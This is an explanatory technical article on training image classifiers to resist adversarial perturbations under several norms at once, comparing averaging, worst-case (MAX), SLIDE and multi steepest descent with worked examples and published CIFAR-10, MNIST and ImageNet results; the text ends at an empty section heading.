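# Training classifiers to resist several perturbation norms at once: averaging, steepest-ascent updates, random norm selection and logit pairing

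## Why robustness under one norm does not carry over to another

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier misclassify it. For example, faint noise over a photograph of a dog, too weak for most viewers to notice, can make an image classifier label it a truck. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on such inputs, and it works fairly well against the kind of alteration used in training. But an alteration can be slight either because no part of the image changes much or because only a few parts change at all, and a classifier trained to resist the first kind often has almost no resistance to the second.

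Since 2019 several groups have tried to train a single classifier that resists perturbations under both norms. Their methods all build on ordinary adversarial training and differ mainly in how they combine the attacks. Some train on all of them, some on the worst one, and some on one drawn at random. Most of the experiments use MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs, usually in a thousand classes).

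### Three ways to measure a change

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation, written δ, is a list of 3,072 changes to add to these numbers. A norm measures the size of the perturbation as a single number. The l∞ norm is the largest absolute change. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

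All the perturbations up to a given size, the radius ε, form a ball around the original image. If an image consisted of only two numbers, the l∞ ball would be a square, the l2 ball a disc and the l1 ball a diamond standing on its corner. A threat model states which perturbations the attacker may use, here those in one of these balls or in the union of several. The usual radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 (about 0.031) for l∞, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1. These radii look very different, so it helps to work out the sizes of a few perturbations in each norm.

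| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | l∞ size (limit 0.031) | l2 size (limit 0.5) | l1 size (limit 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on every value | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| 12 values changed completely, between 0 and 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |
| 0.5 on a single value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.009 on every value | 0.009 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| 12/3,072 (about 1/255) on every value | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12 |

Neither the l∞ ball nor the l1 ball contains the other. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the l∞ limit but exceeds the l1 limit by a factor of about eight. The l1 limit allows 12 values to change completely, which exceeds the l∞ limit by a factor of about 32. Neither ball contains the l2 ball either, because changing one value by 0.5 breaks the l∞ limit, and spreading a change of the same Euclidean length over the whole image breaks the l1 limit.

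*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2022) states that, for an input with d values, neither the l1 ball nor the l∞ ball contains the other as long as ε1 lies between ε∞ and d times ε∞. On CIFAR-10 the upper end of that range is 96.38, far above the customary l1 radius of 12. At l1 radii above 96.38, the l1 ball would contain the l∞ ball, so a classifier robust under l1 would also be robust under l∞.

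An l1 budget limits the total change to an input but not how that change is distributed, and the only limit on a single value is the valid range from 0 to 1. People often describe l1 perturbations as sparse, and l1 attacks do tend to change few values, but a change of about 1/255 to every value also fits the budget of 12. To test how much this concentration matters, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped the change to each value and reran three l1 attacks against ordinary classifiers, in 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. With caps of at most 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success. Results were more varied for adversarially trained classifiers. An l1 defence therefore has to cover moderately spread-out changes as well as a few extreme ones.

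### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that keep the loss low even at the worst perturbation in the ball. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

where x_i is a training image, y_i its correct label, f_θ the classifier, ℓ the loss, and p stands for 1, 2 or ∞. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the perturbation that hurts most. The outer minimum is the trainer's: choose weights for which even that perturbation does little harm.

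Minimising the maximum loss doesn't require differentiating through the search for the worst perturbation, even though that perturbation changes with every weight update. By Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the plain loss at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed. The trainer therefore searches for a perturbation δ that gives a high loss for each image in the batch, holds it fixed, and then updates the weights as if the perturbed images were ordinary training data.

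For a deep network, the search finds only an approximate maximum, and Maini and colleagues note that the theorem then no longer strictly applies. The support for the procedure is empirical, since models trained this way usually resist attacks in the norm they trained on. But if the attack misses the most harmful perturbations, training lowers the loss only around those it found, which matters when several norms are involved.

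### One step of the attack, for each norm

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the original image and repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss, then projects the perturbation back into the ball. Some papers call this step "steepest descent", and PGD itself has "descent" in its name, but "steepest ascent" is clearer because the loss goes up.

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, one entry per colour value. The steepest-ascent step of size α is the v that solves

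$$v_p=\arg\max_{\|v\|_p\le\alpha}\; v^{\top}g$$

In words, among all steps of size at most α it is the one that most increases the loss to first order. The answer depends on the norm that measures the step:

- Under l∞ every value may move by α, so every value does, in the direction that raises the loss. The step is α times the sign of the gradient.
- Under l2 the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α.
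- Under l1 moving any value uses up the same budget, so all of it goes to the value with the largest absolute gradient.

For an image with three values, a gradient of (2, −3, 6) and a step size of 0.07, the l∞ step is (0.07, −0.07, 0.07), the l2 step is (0.02, −0.03, 0.06), and the l1 step is (0, 0, 0.07).

Projection then finds the point of the ball nearest to the new perturbation in Euclidean distance. For l∞, this means clipping each change to between −ε and ε. For l2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. For l1, it means reducing every absolute change by the same amount, stopping at zero, so that the absolute changes sum to ε. For instance, projecting (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) onto an l1 ball of radius 0.6 reduces each absolute change by 0.1 and gives (0.4, −0.2, 0). The attack must also keep every colour value between 0 and 1.

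The pure l1 step is slow because it changes one value per iteration, so fifty iterations reach at most 50 of the 3,072 values. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) replaced it with SLIDE (sparse l1 descent), which takes equal-sized steps on all values whose gradient lies above a chosen percentile. SLIDE also skips values already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range. Maini and colleagues use a variant that moves a random number of the top values, between 5 and 20, at each iteration. The l1 search remains harder even with these changes, and in their ImageNet training Croce and Hein gave l1 attacks 15 steps and the other two norms 5.

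The same first-order arithmetic gives a rough idea of why training under one norm can leave a classifier vulnerable under another. Under l∞, the best perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under l1, it raises the loss by ε times the largest absolute entry, if the valid range leaves room. Suppose one CIFAR-10 classifier has a gradient of 0.01 on each of the 3,072 input values, and another has a gradient of 1 on 12 values and zero elsewhere. At the usual radii, an l∞ attack raises the loss by about 0.96 on the first classifier and 0.38 on the second, so l∞ training would favour the second. An l1 attack raises the loss by 0.12 on the first and, if those 12 values can change completely, by 12 on the second. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows that training for robustness under l∞ need not improve robustness under l1 and can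 reduce it.

Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of a network trained under l∞ on MNIST had learned threshold filters, which respond only when a pixel rises by more than the l∞ radius. Most MNIST pixels are exactly zero, so no permitted l∞ change activates the filters, but an l1 or l2 attack can concentrate its change in a few pixels and push them over the threshold. They also proved, for one artificial task, that no classifier can do well under both l∞ and l1.

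### Clean, average and union accuracy

With several norms, there are several ways to score a classifier. Suppose a classifier is tested on ten images and gets images 1 to 9 right when they are unperturbed, so its clean accuracy is 90%. It still gets images 1 to 5 right under an l∞ attack (50%), images 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 under an l2 attack (60%), and images 1, 2, 6 and 8 under an l1 attack (40%).

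Average robust accuracy is the mean of the accuracies under the three attacks, here 50%. Union accuracy counts only the images that survive every attack, here images 1 and 2, so it is 20%. An attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image succeeds on the other eight, which is why Tramèr and Boneh regard union accuracy as the more natural measure for security. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, as *S2O* (2026) points out, and it falls well below that figure when different attacks defeat different images. Calculating it requires the results for each image, because the three separate percentages do not determine it.

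*Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" differently, to mean the average of the l∞ and l2 accuracies. For the ten images, that would give 55% instead of 20%, so union figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers define the term the same way.

All of these robust accuracies are also upper bounds, because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation that a stronger one might find.

### How single-norm classifiers fare under other norms

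Three papers from 2019 drew attention to this problem. In one of them, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues ran 32 attacks against networks trained on a 100-class part of ImageNet. The attacks were of five types: l1, l2, l∞, image compression and elastic distortion. Robustness to one type often failed to carry over to others, and training against large elastic distortions lowered accuracy under every other type. Training under l2 carried over better than training under l∞, with slightly lower accuracy against l∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the other types.

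On MNIST, a classifier trained to resist one norm can fail completely under another. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained one classifier under l2 and found that l∞ PGD cut its accuracy to 0.4%. Their l∞-trained classifier seemed robust under l2, with 92.8% accuracy against PGD, but an attack that averaged the gradient over random noise around the image reduced this to 0%. That test used an l2 radius of 4, twice what other MNIST studies use, which makes the 0% less surprising. They saw nothing similar on CIFAR-10.

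Tramèr and Boneh found a gap between l∞ and l1 on CIFAR-10, using smaller radii than usual (4/255 for l∞ and about 7.8 for l1). The l∞-trained network scored 71.0% under l∞ attacks but only 16.4% under l1 attacks. The l1-trained network scored 66.2% under l1 and 53.4% under l∞, so at these radii robustness mostly failed to transfer from l∞ to l1, not the reverse.

Croce and Hein give the clearest figures at the usual radii. They trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, from scratch on CIFAR-10 against each norm separately and averaged the results over three runs. They attacked the trained networks with two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size, from the standard test ensemble AutoAttack.

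| Norm used in training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 38.0% | 6.3% |
| l2 | 88.9% | 27.3% | 68.7% | 25.3% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| l1 | 85.9% | 22.1% | 64.9% | 59.5% | 48.8% | 22.1% |

Accuracies are comparable only within a column, because the three radii do not make equally strong attacks. The l∞-trained network does better under l2 than under l∞ only because an l2 radius of 0.5 makes a weaker attack. Under l1, the l1-trained network reaches 59.5% and the l∞-trained network 6.3%. This gap of 53 points is far larger than the difference of about one point between repeated runs. Under l∞, the l1-trained network scores 26 points lower than the l∞-trained one. Accuracies under l2 vary much less, from 59.7% to 68.7%. Croce and Hein attribute this pattern to geometry, since l1 and l∞ attacks produce very different perturbations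 and l2 lies between them.

Average accuracy hides most of this. The l∞-trained and l2-trained networks have nearly the same average, 38.0% and 40.5%, but their union accuracies are 6.3% and 20.9%. The l2-trained network's union accuracy is lower than each of its single-norm accuracies, so some images are classified correctly under the l1 attack but misclassified under another.

Better training under l∞ does not close the gap. A much larger network that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020 with extra data reached 65.6% under l∞ but only 8.1% under l1. On ImageNet, where Croce and Hein used radii of 4/255 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1, an l∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 29.8% under l∞, 17.7% under l2 and 0.0% under l1. Two l∞-trained vision transformers, a newer type of network, scored 40.1% and 45.3% under l2 but only about 3% under l1.

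A classifier can also quickly lose the robustness it already has. Croce and Hein trained an l1-trained ResNet-18 for three more passes through the data under l∞ alone. Its l∞ accuracy rose from 22.0% to 44.2%, but its l1 accuracy fell from 60.3% to 25.4%.

Single-norm results depend on the attack used in training, especially for l1. The l1-trained CIFAR-10 network of Maini and colleagues kept 69.1% accuracy against the l1 PGD attack it had trained on, but only 7.9% against their full set of l1 attacks. This pattern suggests gradient masking, in which the loss gives gradient attacks no useful direction. Because that network was hardly robust under its own norm, its near-zero scores under l2 and l∞ are weak evidence about whether robustness transfers. The l1-trained network in the table is better evidence because it withstood a stronger l1 attack.

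Public rankings of robust models mostly do not show this weakness. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Adversarial Frontiers* that available benchmarks leave out robustness to sparse perturbations, under l1 or l0 (the number of changed values). The large network that scored 65.6% under l∞ was among the strongest entries in one such ranking, yet l1 attacks succeed against it on more than 90% of images.

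## Averaging over the norms, or training on the worst one

Training against one norm protects poorly against the others, so one remedy is to attack the network in every norm during training. This produces several perturbed versions of each image. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to use them. Their "avg" strategy (AVG) trains on all the versions, and their "max" strategy (MAX) trains only on the version with the highest loss. Researchers still use both as baselines, and *Generalist++* included averaged training among its own in 2025.

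### Two risks and two training losses

The two strategies correspond to two ways of counting errors. Let S be a set of allowed perturbations, such as an l∞ ball. The adversarial risk of a classifier f is the share of inputs for which at least one perturbation in S causes a misclassification:

$$R(f;S)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\neq y\}\Big]$$

For n sets, one per norm, Tramèr and Boneh define an average risk and a maximum risk:

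$$R_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(f;S_i)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{max}}=R(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n)$$

Of the two scores introduced earlier, average robust accuracy is one minus the average risk, and union accuracy is one minus the maximum risk. Neither risk covers perturbations that blend two norms, which Tramèr and Boneh study separately.

A count of misclassifications has no useful gradient, so the trainer minimises the loss ℓ instead. If δ_i is the perturbation that the attack in norm i finds for the image x, the two training losses are

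$$L_{\text{AVG}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_i),y\big)\qquad\qquad L_{\text{MAX}}=\max_{i}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_i),y\big)$$

MAX can choose only among the perturbations that the single-norm attacks find. As Maini and colleagues point out, it would train on the worst perturbation in the union if each attack found the worst one for its own norm.

### One training step

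Averaging over the norms and training on the worst one both start with the same attacks. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 experiments with l∞ and l1, the trainer holds the weights fixed and attacks each image in a batch of 128 separately under each norm, with 10 iterations for l∞ and 20 for l1.

Under AVG, the trainer computes the loss on both perturbed versions of every image, 256 images in total, and updates the weights once using the mean. Under MAX, the trainer keeps only the version of each image with the higher loss, so the update uses 128 images and can include both l∞ and l1 perturbations.

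The attacks account for most of the computation. Each attack iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the two attacks together take 30 forward-backward pairs per image. The update adds two more pairs for AVG and one for MAX, which also requires comparing the losses. Ordinary l∞ training with the same settings would take 11 pairs. The computation for both strategies grows roughly in proportion to the number of norms, which Tramèr and Boneh list as an open problem. AVG also needs more memory for its update. On CIFAR-10 it exceeded their graphics processor's memory, so they halved the batch size and doubled the number of training steps.

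### A worked example with a linear loss

Suppose an input x has three values and the loss is linear, w·x. Let the radii be 0.5 for l∞, 0.7 for l2 and 1 for l1. As in the earlier first-order arithmetic, the l∞ attack raises the loss by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, the l2 attack by 0.7 times the Euclidean length of w, and the l1 attack by the largest absolute weight.

| Weights | l∞ gain | l2 gain | l1 gain | Mean gain (AVG) | Perturbation used by MAX |
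|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 2.32 | 3 | 2.61 | l1: (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.21 | 1 | 1.24 | l∞: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The l1 attack raises the loss most when one weight dominates, and the l∞ attack raises it most when the weights are equal. The choice of which attack to train on matters because, with a linear loss, the gradient of the added loss with respect to the weights is the perturbation itself, so training lowers the weights in proportion to the perturbation.

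With weights (3, 1, 1), MAX trains on (1, 0, 0) and lowers only the first weight. AVG trains on the l∞ perturbation (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the l2 perturbation (0.63, 0.21, 0.21) and the l1 perturbation (1, 0, 0). Their mean is (0.71, 0.24, 0.24), so AVG lowers all three weights, the first about three times as fast as the others. With weights (1, 1, 1), MAX lowers all three equally. The l1 attack is now equally strong whichever single value it changes. If it changes the first, AVG's mean perturbation is (0.63, 0.30, 0.30).

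If nothing else acts on the weights, MAX lowers the first weight from 3 to 2. At (2, 1, 1), the l1 and l∞ gains are both 2. A small update against either norm then makes the other the worst, so MAX alternates between them. This alternation balances the norms, but large steps or noisy gradients can turn it into swings.

At these radii the l2 attack is never the worst, whatever the weights. The sum of the squared weights is at most the sum of the absolute weights times the largest absolute weight, so the l2 gain stays just below the larger of the other two gains. A trainer using MAX would compute the l2 attack at every step and always discard the result, while under AVG the l2 attack would supply a third of the training data.

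*Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar result for linear regression, where each attack also acts as a penalty on the weights: l∞ penalises the sum of their absolute values, l2 their Euclidean length and l1 the largest absolute value. MAX applies the most severe of these penalties, and AVG a mix of all three.

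### The case for averaging

AVG trains on every perturbation generated for an image. With three norms, MAX discards two of every three, including some that are almost as harmful as the one it keeps. If the losses for an image are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, MAX trains only on the first attack, though the network is about equally weak against all three.

The sudden switches are a second problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who independently arrived at worst-case training over attack types in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, warn that putting all the weight on one attack can make training unstable. The analysis by Xiao and colleagues supports this under simplifying assumptions, since their bound on how abruptly the gradient can change is the mean of the single-norm bounds for AVG and the largest of them for MAX. In their CIFAR-10 experiments,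 robust accuracy fluctuated from epoch to epoch under both strategies. Averaging the network's weights over the later epochs steadied robust accuracy and raised it by 1.6 points for AVG and 2.7 for MAX.

AVG also depends less than MAX on the attacks being equally strong. If the l1 attack is weak, the perturbations it finds have losses that are too low, so MAX may rarely select them. AVG still trains on them, although they are weaker than they should be. This matters because l1 attacks are the hardest of the three to run well.

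### The case for the maximum

MAX trains directly against an attacker who picks the worst norm for each image. Suppose one network has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 2.2 under the three attacks, and another has 0.9 under each. The first is better under AVG because its mean loss is lower (0.8 against 0.9), but the second is better under MAX because its largest loss is lower. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a loss of 2.2 means the network gives the correct class a probability of only about 11%, so an attacker using the third norm would nearly always succeed. The second network gives the correct class a probability of about 41% under every attack.

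Wang and colleagues express the same advantage as a guarantee. Minimising the maximum loss means finding the smallest t such that the loss under every attack is at most t. A low average gives a much weaker guarantee, because with n norms a single loss can be up to n times the average.

By the same inequality, if training brings the average loss close to zero, the maximum must also be close to zero. The choice between the two strategies therefore matters mainly when the network can't fit all the attacks at once.

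A trainer can also choose something in between. Wang and colleagues give each of K attacks a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to one, and have the attacker choose the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\ell_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Big\|w-\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\Big\|_2^2$$

where ℓ_i is the loss under attack i. The second term penalises unequal weights. When γ is close to zero, all the weight goes to the worst attack, as in MAX, and when γ is very large, the weights become equal, as in AVG. If the losses are the gains from the first row of the table (2.5, 2.32 and 3), γ = 1 gives weights of 22.6%, 4.8% and 72.6%. With γ = 10 each weight is close to a third.

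### SLIDE, a faster l1 attack

Both strategies need an l1 attack that is strong after few iterations, since training runs it on every image at every step. Plain l1 steepest ascent is too slow because each iteration changes only one value in the image but takes as much computation as changing them all. Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE instead changes every value whose absolute gradient is at or above the q-th percentile. The changes in each step are equal in size, and their sizes add up to the step size.

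With q at 99%, each step changes about 31 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so a step of size 1 moves each by about 0.03. On undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, SLIDE with a suitable q raised the loss far more than plain l1 PGD and did about as well as EAD, a slower l1 attack based on optimisation. The CIFAR-10 network trained with MAX had 63.1% accuracy under SLIDE and 63.0% under EAD.

When Tramèr and Boneh trained with SLIDE at a constant q, the network overfitted to perturbations of that one sparsity and did not become robust in general. They therefore drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, so each step changed between about 15 and 614 values. They also found 10 iterations too few for a strong attack and used 20.

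Croce and Hein (2021) later explained in *Mind the Box* why spreading the step works and where SLIDE falls short. The plain step is the steepest only if a value can change without limit. When values must stay between 0 and 1, the best step pushes the value with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest, and so on until the budget is used up. For an image with random values and an l1 radius of 12, this changes more than 24 values on average.

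The best number of values to change at each step depends on the image and the gradient, but SLIDE uses a fixed percentile throughout an attack. SLIDE also projects onto the l1 ball before clipping to the valid range, which can waste part of the budget and put some allowed perturbations out of reach. Croce and Hein built l1-APGD to fix both problems. It starts by changing many values and narrows them down as it goes. With 100 iterations against an l2-trained CIFAR-10 network, it cut accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE. Tests that rely on SLIDE can therefore overstate l1 robustness by several percentage points.

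### Tramèr and Boneh's experiments

On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh trained a small convolutional network against all three norms, with radii of 0.3 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. On CIFAR-10 they trained a larger network, a wide ResNet, against only l∞ and l1, with radii of 4/255 and 2000/255. They tested each network on 1,000 images with attacks that included PGD and SLIDE, run for 100 steps with repeated random restarts, and gradient-free attacks that use only the classifier's decisions.

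| Training | Clean | l∞ | l2 | l1 | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, AVG | 97.3% | 76.7% | 58.3% | 53.9% | 63.0% | 49.9% |
| MNIST, MAX | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 63.4% | 52.4% |
| MNIST, ceiling | – | 91.1% | 71.8% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, AVG | 91.1% | 64.1% | – | 60.8% | 62.5% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | – | 62.5% | 64.1% | 61.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ceiling | – | 71.0% | – | 66.2% | 68.6% | 66.2% |

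The ceilings come from specialised networks, each trained and tested on one norm. A single CIFAR-10 network that matched both specialists would average 68.6%. Its union accuracy would be 66.2%, the lower of the two specialists' accuracies, if every image that failed under l∞ also failed under l1, but only 37.2% if no image failed under both. The union ceiling assumes the first case, so it represents a network that loses no accuracy by defending against both norms.

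The accuracy of a network trained on a single norm is a useful comparison but not a strict upper limit, because training on several norms can sometimes improve accuracy under one of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Maini and colleagues, an AVG network scored 65.0% under l2, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on l2 alone.

Both strategies clearly beat training on one norm. The best single-norm networks had union accuracies of 53.1% on CIFAR-10 and only 6.8% on MNIST. MAX falls about 5 points short of the ceiling on CIFAR-10 but 19 points short on MNIST, partly because the MNIST networks had learned to mask their gradients. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable if the norms conflict, as Tramèr and Boneh proved for their artificial task.

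The evidence that MAX is better than AVG is much weaker. MAX leads in union accuracy by 2.5 points on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, or 25 and 17 test images, and Tramèr and Boneh report one network per strategy. MAX also has the higher average accuracy on both datasets, although AVG targets the average. When they replaced the l1 and l2 attacks with small rotations and shifts of the image, MAX led in union accuracy by only 0.9 points on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

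Most of the CIFAR-10 images that fail under one norm also fail under the other. Under MAX, 34.3% of images fail under l∞, 37.5% under l1 and 38.9% under at least one, so 32.9% fail under both and only 6% under exactly one. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the norm. Both CIFAR-10 networks also reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the robustness they lacked was on new images. That may also explain why the two strategies gave such similar results, since they differ little once the network fits every attack.

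### Later comparisons of the two

Other groups have since used both strategies to train classifiers on all three norms, with mixed results. Maini and colleagues used the same MNIST radii as Tramèr and Boneh. On CIFAR-10, they and Xiao's group both tested at the usual radii, except that they used 0.03 instead of 8/255 for l∞.

| Experiment | l∞: AVG | l∞: MAX | l1: AVG | l1: MAX | Union: AVG | Union: MAX |
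|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues, MNIST | 65.2% | 51.0% | 39.2% | 52.6% | 34.9% | 42.1% |
| Maini and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 42.5% | 44.9% | 54.0% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 34.9% |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 46.9% | 58.8% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 46.1% |

In all three experiments, MAX improves accuracy under whichever of l1 and l∞ AVG handles worse (l1 on MNIST, l∞ on CIFAR-10) and loses accuracy under the other, as a worst-case method should. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Maini and colleagues, however, MAX gained 2.4 points under l∞ but lost 14.6 under l1, which made l1 the norm with the lowest accuracy and put union accuracy below AVG's. One possible reason is that the l1 attack used in training missed perturbations that the stronger test attacks found, so MAX selected l1 too rarely.

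Both strategies were also hard to tune. On MNIST, Maini and colleagues had to raise the l1 training radius from 10 to 12 for both, and they stopped MAX after four epochs because further training favoured l∞. On CIFAR-10, they trained both with an l2 radius of 0.3 although they tested at 0.5. Only 10% of the MNIST settings they tried for MAX gave a union accuracy above 40%, and AVG was even more sensitive to its settings.

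Xiao and colleagues give the best evidence that each strategy does better on the measure it targets, because they repeated every experiment five times. MAX led by 2.8 points in union accuracy and AVG by 2.1 points in average accuracy (56.9% against 54.8%), and the spread between runs was about half a point or less. But they tested only PGD-type attacks. Their union accuracy of 40.1% for an l∞-trained network also looks wrong, because that network scored only 17.2% under l1, and union accuracy cannot exceed l1 accuracy on the same images.

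Methods between AVG and MAX do at least as well. On MNIST with l2 and l∞ attacks, Wang and colleagues' adjustable weighting beat plain averaging against the stronger of the two attacks, by 1.2 points on one small network and 0.5 on another. Xiao and colleagues did the opposite of MAX, giving larger updates to the norms with lower losses. On CIFAR-10 this matched MAX in union accuracy (46.1%), which MAX is designed to improve, and beat AVG in average accuracy (59.2%). This suggests that the attack with the highest loss during training is not always the most useful one to train on.

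## Choosing the steepest-ascent step at every iteration

AVG and MAX both begin by running a complete attack in each norm, without using the results of one attack in another. Maini and colleagues proposed replacing these separate attacks with a single attack that considers every norm at each step. They named it multi steepest descent (MSD), although it increases the loss, as PGD does. Researchers still train with MSD. For example, Zhang and Wang (2026) use it in *Robust CurveMoE* to build mixture-of-experts models, which route each input to one of several specialised subnetworks.

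### One search instead of three

An attacker who may use any of the three norms can choose any perturbation in the union of the three balls. A PGD attack under l1 searches only part of that region, because it projects back into the l1 ball after every step. Maini and colleagues call such single-norm attacks "myopic" because they exclude perturbations that only the other norms allow.

The criticism matters only because attacks are imperfect. If they were perfect, MAX would already train on the worst perturbation in the union. An attack can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small permitted change lowers the loss, and a step under a different norm may lead away from it. MSD therefore adds new paths to the search, but its final perturbation always lies in a ball that one of the separate attacks also searches.

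### The algorithm

Write δ^(t) for the perturbation after t iterations, v_p for the steepest-ascent step under norm p, and P_p for projection onto that norm's ball. One iteration of MSD is

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)}=P_p\big(\delta^{(t)}+v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big)\;\text{ for } p\in\{1,2,\infty\},\qquad \delta^{(t+1)}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}),y\big)$$

For each training image, the attack proceeds as follows:

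1. Start from a perturbation of zero, or from a random one.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
3. From that perturbation, take one steepest-ascent step under each norm, which gives three candidates.
4. Project each candidate onto the ball of its own norm.
5. Run the three candidates through the network and keep the one with the highest loss.
6. Repeat from the second line for a fixed number of iterations, then train on the last perturbation.

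The result always lies in one of the balls, because the attack keeps a single candidate after projecting it onto its ball. Averaging the candidates would not guarantee this. With an l∞ radius of 2 and an l1 radius of 3, the perturbations (2, 2) and (3, 0) are both allowed, but their average, (2.5, 1), exceeds both limits.

All three candidates use the same backward pass because the gradient depends only on the current perturbation. The norm determines only how the attack turns that gradient into a step. Comparing the candidates takes three forward passes, so Croce and Hein estimate that MSD needs roughly twice as much computation as training on one norm. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 306 seconds with MSD, 466 with MAX and 151 with l∞ training alone.

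For l1, MSD uses the faster step described earlier, which moves the k values with the largest gradients, with k drawn at random between 5 and 20. Each value moves by α/k, so the l1 length of the step is α for any k. For example, with a step size of 1 and k = 10, ten values each move by 0.1. As in SLIDE, the step skips values that are at the end of their valid range. Maini and colleagues found that drawing k at random also reduced gradient masking.

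### A worked trace

Suppose an image has two values, which the attack changes by δ₁ and δ₂, and that the loss is

$$\ell(\delta)=\delta_1+2\delta_1^2+2\delta_2$$

Its gradient is (1 + 4δ₁, 2). Let the radii be 2 for l∞ and 3 for l1, in arbitrary units, so the l∞ ball is a square and the l1 ball is a diamond whose corners stick out beyond the square's sides. The step sizes are 1 for l∞ and 2 for l1. The l1 step here changes one value. MSD starts from zero and proceeds as follows:

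| Iteration | Current perturbation | Gradient | l∞ candidate | l1 candidate | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 1), loss 5 | (0, 2), loss 4 | l∞ |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (5, 2) | (2, 2), loss 14 | (2.5, 0.5), loss 16 | l1 |
| 3 | (2.5, 0.5) | (11, 2) | (2, 1.5), loss 13 | (3, 0), loss 21 | l1 |

In the second iteration, the l1 step adds 2 to the first value and gives (3, 1), whose l1 size is 4. Projection subtracts 0.5 from each value, which gives (2.5, 0.5). In the third iteration, the l∞ step gives (3.5, 1.5), which is clipped to (2, 1.5). The l1 step gives (4.5, 0.5), which projects to (3, 0). Further iterations stay at (3, 0).

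Run separately, the l∞ attack goes from (1, 1) to (2, 2), a corner of the square, and stops there with a loss of 14. The l1 attack changes only δ₂, because the gradient is larger in that coordinate while δ₁ is zero, and it stops at (0, 3) with a loss of 6. MAX would therefore train on (2, 2), while MSD trains on (3, 0), where the loss is 21, the highest in the union.

The l1 attack missed (3, 0), even though that point lies in the l1 ball. MSD reached it because an l∞ step changed both values at once and moved the attack to a point where the first value mattered more. An l1 attack that starts at (1, 0) also reaches (3, 0), so random restarts might provide some of MSD's advantage over separate attacks, though they would require extra computation.

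### Why MSD can miss the maximum

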